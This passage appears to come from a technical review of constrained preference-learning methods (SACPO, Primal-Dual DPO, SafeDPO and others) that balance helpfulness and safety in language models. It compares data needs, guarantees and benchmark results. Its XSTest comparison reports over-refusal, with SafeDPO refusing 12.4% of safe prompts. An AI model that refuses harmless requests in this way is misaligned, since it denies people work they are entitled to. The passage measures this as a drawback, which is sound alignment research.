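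Wachi and colleagues also propose P-SACPO, a way to search that takes less compute. They train one model for helpfulness and a second with a deliberately large λ, then average the two networks' weights. If the developer could average the log-probabilities of whole responses and renormalise, giving the safer model a share q of the average would produce exactly the policy for qλ. Averaging network weights only approximates this, so the developer still has to measure the merged model's safety.

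### Updating the multiplier without a cost model

Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, build on the same two steps. Their method, Primal-Dual DPO, first trains π_r on helpfulness comparisons. It then solves the closed-form policy for the safety score and substitutes the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. The probability that annotators judge y₊ safer than y₋ becomes σ of

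(β/λ) · [ln(π(y₊) / π_ref(y₊)) − ln(π_r(y₊) / π_ref(y₊))] − (β/λ) · [ln(π(y₋) / π_ref(y₋)) − ln(π_r(y₋) / π_ref(y₋))]

The reference model's probabilities cancel, which leaves

(β/λ) · [ln(π(y₊) / π_r(y₊)) − ln(π(y₋) / π_r(y₋))]

This is the quantity in the loss for SACPO's safety step. SACPO's derivation works at any λ, although Wei and colleagues say their objective differs from SACPO's because SACPO requires the optimal λ in advance. Their addition is a rule for updating λ.

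The rule estimates the trained model's average cost from reference responses that annotators have labelled safe or unsafe, weighting each response by π / π_ref. It requires no cost model and no new responses. But when training has moved the model far from the reference, a few responses receive most of the total weight, as in the one-shot calculation.

In the experiments, the adaptive version started from a model trained at λ = 2 and made 20 more updates, which took less than an hour. For the cost estimate it used 1,024 prompts with two labelled responses each. The thresholds it was given worked poorly as limits on cost:

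| Threshold on average cost | Measured average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | −12.23 | 1.45 |
| 1.20 | −10.06 | 2.36 |
| 1.24 | −7.40 | 4.06 |
| 1.28 | −3.02 | 6.36 |
| 1.40 | −0.84 | 8.06 |

Raising the threshold from 1.16 to 1.28 raised the average cost by 9.2 points. All five models were safer than their thresholds required, most of them by a wide margin. Part of the reason is that the method has only one label per response, which it converts to a fixed positive or negative cost. The estimate therefore captures the share of unsafe responses but little of how costly they are. A developer can use this threshold to adjust the trade-off, but has to find the right setting by trial and error.

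The accompanying theorem applies to a random mixture of all the models produced during training. Its error terms grow with the number of possible prompts and responses, so it is useful only for small problems.

Wei and colleagues also propose a variant, PD-IPO, that does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. It replaces each score with the probability that a response would win a comparison against a random response from the reference model. Huang and colleagues had listed more general preference models as future work. However, PD-IPO needs many comparisons. In the experiments, each response's probabilities came from 1,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 1,000 for cost.

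### Ruling out unsafe responses

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) requires every response to be safe. The ideal policy then has a simple form, in which unsafe responses get probability zero and each safe response gets a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(r / β).

If the full answer is the only unsafe response in the three-response example, the ideal model under the stricter rule gives the cautious answer 80% of the time and refuses 20%. Its average reward is 0.80, almost the same as the 0.82 under the average constraint, which still allowed the full answer 18% of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference model is higher, at 0.79 instead of 0.22.

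SafeDPO approximates this policy by editing the helpfulness comparisons. It keeps a pair unchanged if the preferred response is safe, swaps the preference labels if only the preferred response is unsafe, and discards the pair if both responses are unsafe. It then runs ordinary DPO on the edited data, so it needs safety labels but no score models.

The one extra hyperparameter, Δ, increases the gap between safe and unsafe responses that the loss targets. It does not change the ideal policy, whose gap is already infinite. Training never reaches that policy, because a real network gives every response some probability. No dataset contains every unsafe response either, so the hard constraint is a training target, and the finished model is not guaranteed to satisfy it.

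Kim and colleagues tested SafeDPO on models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, and a cost model rated between 95.5% and 97.9% of the responses as safe. In a human evaluation on 100 prompts, SafeDPO scored 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, compared with 0.932 and 0.497 for Safe RLHF. The scores are nearly equal, but SafeDPO is much simpler to train. The model before alignment scored 0.43 for safety and 0.868 for helpfulness, so both methods greatly reduced helpfulness on these prompts.

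There is also a middle course, which is to tolerate a small share of unsafe responses. Suppose each unsafe response incurs a penalty C. To prove that their ideal policy is the limit of such penalties, Kim and colleagues show that the unsafe share stays below ε on every prompt if

C ≥ r_max − r_min + β ln((1 − δ) / δ) + β ln((1 − ε) / ε)

where δ is the smallest share of safe responses that the reference model gives to any prompt. For a 1% share in the example, the formula gives C = 6.6, while 5.9 is actually enough. The one-shot method can find the smaller number if the developer replaces the safety score with −1 for unsafe responses and 0 for safe ones. The constraint then limits the average share of unsafe responses.

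### Steadier updates during training

Methods that adjust λ while the model trains, such as Safe RLHF, can overshoot and circle around the solution. Li and colleagues address this with an optimistic primal-dual method. In its simplest form, each update uses a forecast of the next gradient, calculated as twice the current gradient minus the previous one. The gradient for λ is the slack, so if a shortfall is shrinking, the forecast shortfall is smaller than the current one and λ slows down before it overshoots.

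In the earlier two-number example, 100 rounds of ordinary updates with a step size of 0.1 left the numbers 64% farther from the solution than they started. Applying the correction to both numbers leaves them about 39% closer instead.

Li and colleagues also place the existing methods in one framework, where they differ in how far the model trains before each update of λ. Safe RLHF takes a few gradient steps, CAID trains almost to completion, and the one-shot method replaces training with the exact formula.

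The last model and multiplier provably approach the solution at a geometric rate if the policy can be any distribution. If the policy is a neural network, they are only guaranteed to come near it. The remaining error depends partly on the smallest probability that the reference model gives to any response, which is tiny when responses are hundreds of words long.

The experiments show that the optimistic method tolerates large step sizes. In a problem with two responses and β = 0.05, ordinary updates with a step size of 0.6 never converged, while optimistic ones did. A linear approximation suggests that ordinary updates would also have converged at step sizes below about 0.24. In a test on Alpaca-7B, Li and colleagues again chose large steps to make the ordinary method unstable. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and scored higher on both measures, although it corrected only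 the multiplier, not the PPO step. Neither test compares the optimistic method with a well-tuned version of the ordinary one.

### The methods side by side

The table counts language-model training runs for one constraint and leaves out the training of score models. The last column gives the largest model that each method's developers tested.

| Method | Data needed | Training runs | Who sets the trade-off | Constraint | Guarantee | Largest model |
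|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot (MoCAN, PeCAN) | Score models or comparisons | 1 with score models, 3 with comparisons | Developer sets a margin, a calculation gives λ | Average | Near the optimum if the network is flexible enough | 7B |
| CAID | Score models or comparisons | 1 per round, plus 2 with comparisons | Developer sets a margin, feedback adjusts λ | Average | Near the optimum if the network is flexible enough | 7B |
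| Constrained DPO | Score models | 1 per trial value of λ | Developer sets a limit, feedback adjusts λ | Average | Optimal only if the policy can be any distribution | 7B |
| SACPO | Separate helpfulness and safety labels | 2 | Developer chooses λ | Average | Weakens exponentially with the error in λ | 7B |
| Primal-Dual DPO | Comparisons, plus safe/unsafe labels to update λ | 2, plus short updates | Developer chooses λ or a threshold | Average | Covers a random mixture of models | 8B |
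| SafeDPO | Helpfulness comparisons and safe/unsafe labels | 1 | The ban on unsafe responses, with Δ affecting training | Every response | Ideal policy gives no unsafe response | 13B |
| Optimistic primal-dual | Score models | 1 | Developer sets a limit, feedback adjusts λ | Average | Last model ends near the optimum with suitable step sizes | 7B |

Even 13 billion parameters is small by current standards, and some newer work uses smaller models. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, tests its Lagrangian method on a model with 70 million parameters. Results at these sizes don't show how well any of the methods would work on a frontier model.

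There is also little evidence from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer. The closest example here is *AP-GRPO* (2026), which reconstructs impaired speech. It adds an adaptive multiplier to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several responses to the same input. This shows that adaptive multipliers can work with GRPO, but the task is very different from keeping a chat model safe.

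### What the direct comparisons show

Wei and colleagues used several methods to train two newer base models and scored the results with the Beaver reward and cost models. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Safety, Llama3-8B | Reward, Llama3-8B | Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | Reward, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 0.92 | −5.27 | 3.19 | −0.18 |
| PeCAN (λ = 3.2) | 0.49 | −5.01 | 3.49 | −0.30 |
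| SACPO (λ = 4) | −0.22 | −1.39 | 6.83 | 2.29 |
| SafeDPO | 12.97 | 1.11 | 8.06 | 0.77 |
| Primal-Dual DPO (λ = 3) | 13.63 | 2.65 | 8.33 | 1.73 |
| PD-IPO (λ = 0.75) | 16.07 | 6.20 | 17.11 | 3.19 |

The PeCAN model in the table had probably barely trained, which would explain why the method appears to do nothing. Wei and colleagues lowered the learning rate to 0.000001 for every method on these base models, but PeCAN uses LoRA, and its usual rate is 500 times higher. They also took λ = 3.2 from the original paper instead of calculating it for each base model, because the released code relied on score files collected in advance. The comparison therefore doesn't test the calculation of λ, which is the step that distinguishes the one-shot method. Primal-Dual DPO also did better on Alpaca-7B, where PeCAN kept its original settings, but PeCAN's λ was again fixed.

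The gap between SACPO and Primal-Dual DPO must also come from something other than their objectives. At a fixed λ they minimise the same loss, and SACPO's larger λ should have made its model safer, but on Llama3-8B its model was nearly 14 points less safe. SACPO's batches were four times as large per processor, so with the same number of processors it would have made a quarter as many updates in its single pass over the data. Each result also comes from one training run.

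A different comparison by Kim and colleagues shows a drawback of a hard constraint. It used XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, and GPT-5.1 judged the responses. Many of the safe prompts merely sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game.

| Method | Refusals of safe prompts | Harmless responses to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
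| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

A perfect score on 200 unsafe prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. The perfect score depended on swapping the labels. When Kim and colleagues instead removed the pairs whose preferred response was unsafe, only 26.5% of responses to unsafe prompts were harmless.

The main comparisons in these papers leave out MoCAN with a calculated multiplier, and they include CAID only in its comparison with the one-shot method. Wei and colleagues say they excluded CAID because its code was unavailable, although Zhang and colleagues link to a repository. A ranking of all the methods would therefore be guesswork.

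### Which method to use

If reliable score models are available, MoCAN takes the least compute to aim for a stated margin. If only comparisons are available, SACPO takes one fewer training run than PeCAN, but the developer has to choose λ. Helpfulness labels may matter less than expected. When Wei and colleagues trained the first model of Primal-Dual DPO on 1% of the 27,000 helpfulness comparisons, the final model's average reward fell by only 0.8 points.

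A sweep over λ is enough if nobody has a particular margin in mind. The developer trains a few models at different multipliers and asks people which balance they prefer. The sweep has to be repeated for each base model because the effect of λ varies between them. In Primal-Dual DPO, raising λ from 1 to 3 improved safety by 8.0 points and lowered reward by 0.9 points on Llama3-8B, but on Qwen2.5-7B it improved safety by only 3.2 points and lowered reward by 3.1.

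A developer can preview the trade-off before training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) calculates λ from a small calibration set and uses the combined score to choose among responses from an unchanged model. The calculated λ solves the constrained problem when the method chooses among complete responses, but it is only a heuristic when the method steers the text word by word. If selecting responses this way works well enough, training may be unnecessary, although every answer then requires several samples.

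The one-shot method makes sense when there is a single constraint with a numerical margin and enough sampled responses to estimate λ well. It replaces a sweep over λ with one training run.

Iteration is worthwhile when the model still misses its margin after longer training at the same λ. It is also better to iterate from the start if the margin exceeds anything in the sampled responses or if several constraints compete. CAID is the natural choice for a developer who already uses DPO, but each update requires many new responses (Zhang and colleagues generated 38,400 per update). A developer who already trains with PPO can instead adjust λ during the run, and the optimistic correction adds little overhead because it only requires storing the previous slack.

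A hard constraint suits applications where a single unsafe answer does serious damage and annotators can label such answers reliably. Suppose 10,000 prompts include 100 dangerous ones and 500 that only sound dangerous. At the XSTest rates, SafeDPO would give about 14 fewer harmful answers than SACPO and refuse about 50 more harmless requests. A medical or legal service might find those extra refusals unacceptable. It could instead limit the share of unsafe responses, or use the per-prompt constraints that Hounie and colleagues propose, which also cap the probability of refusing safe training prompts.
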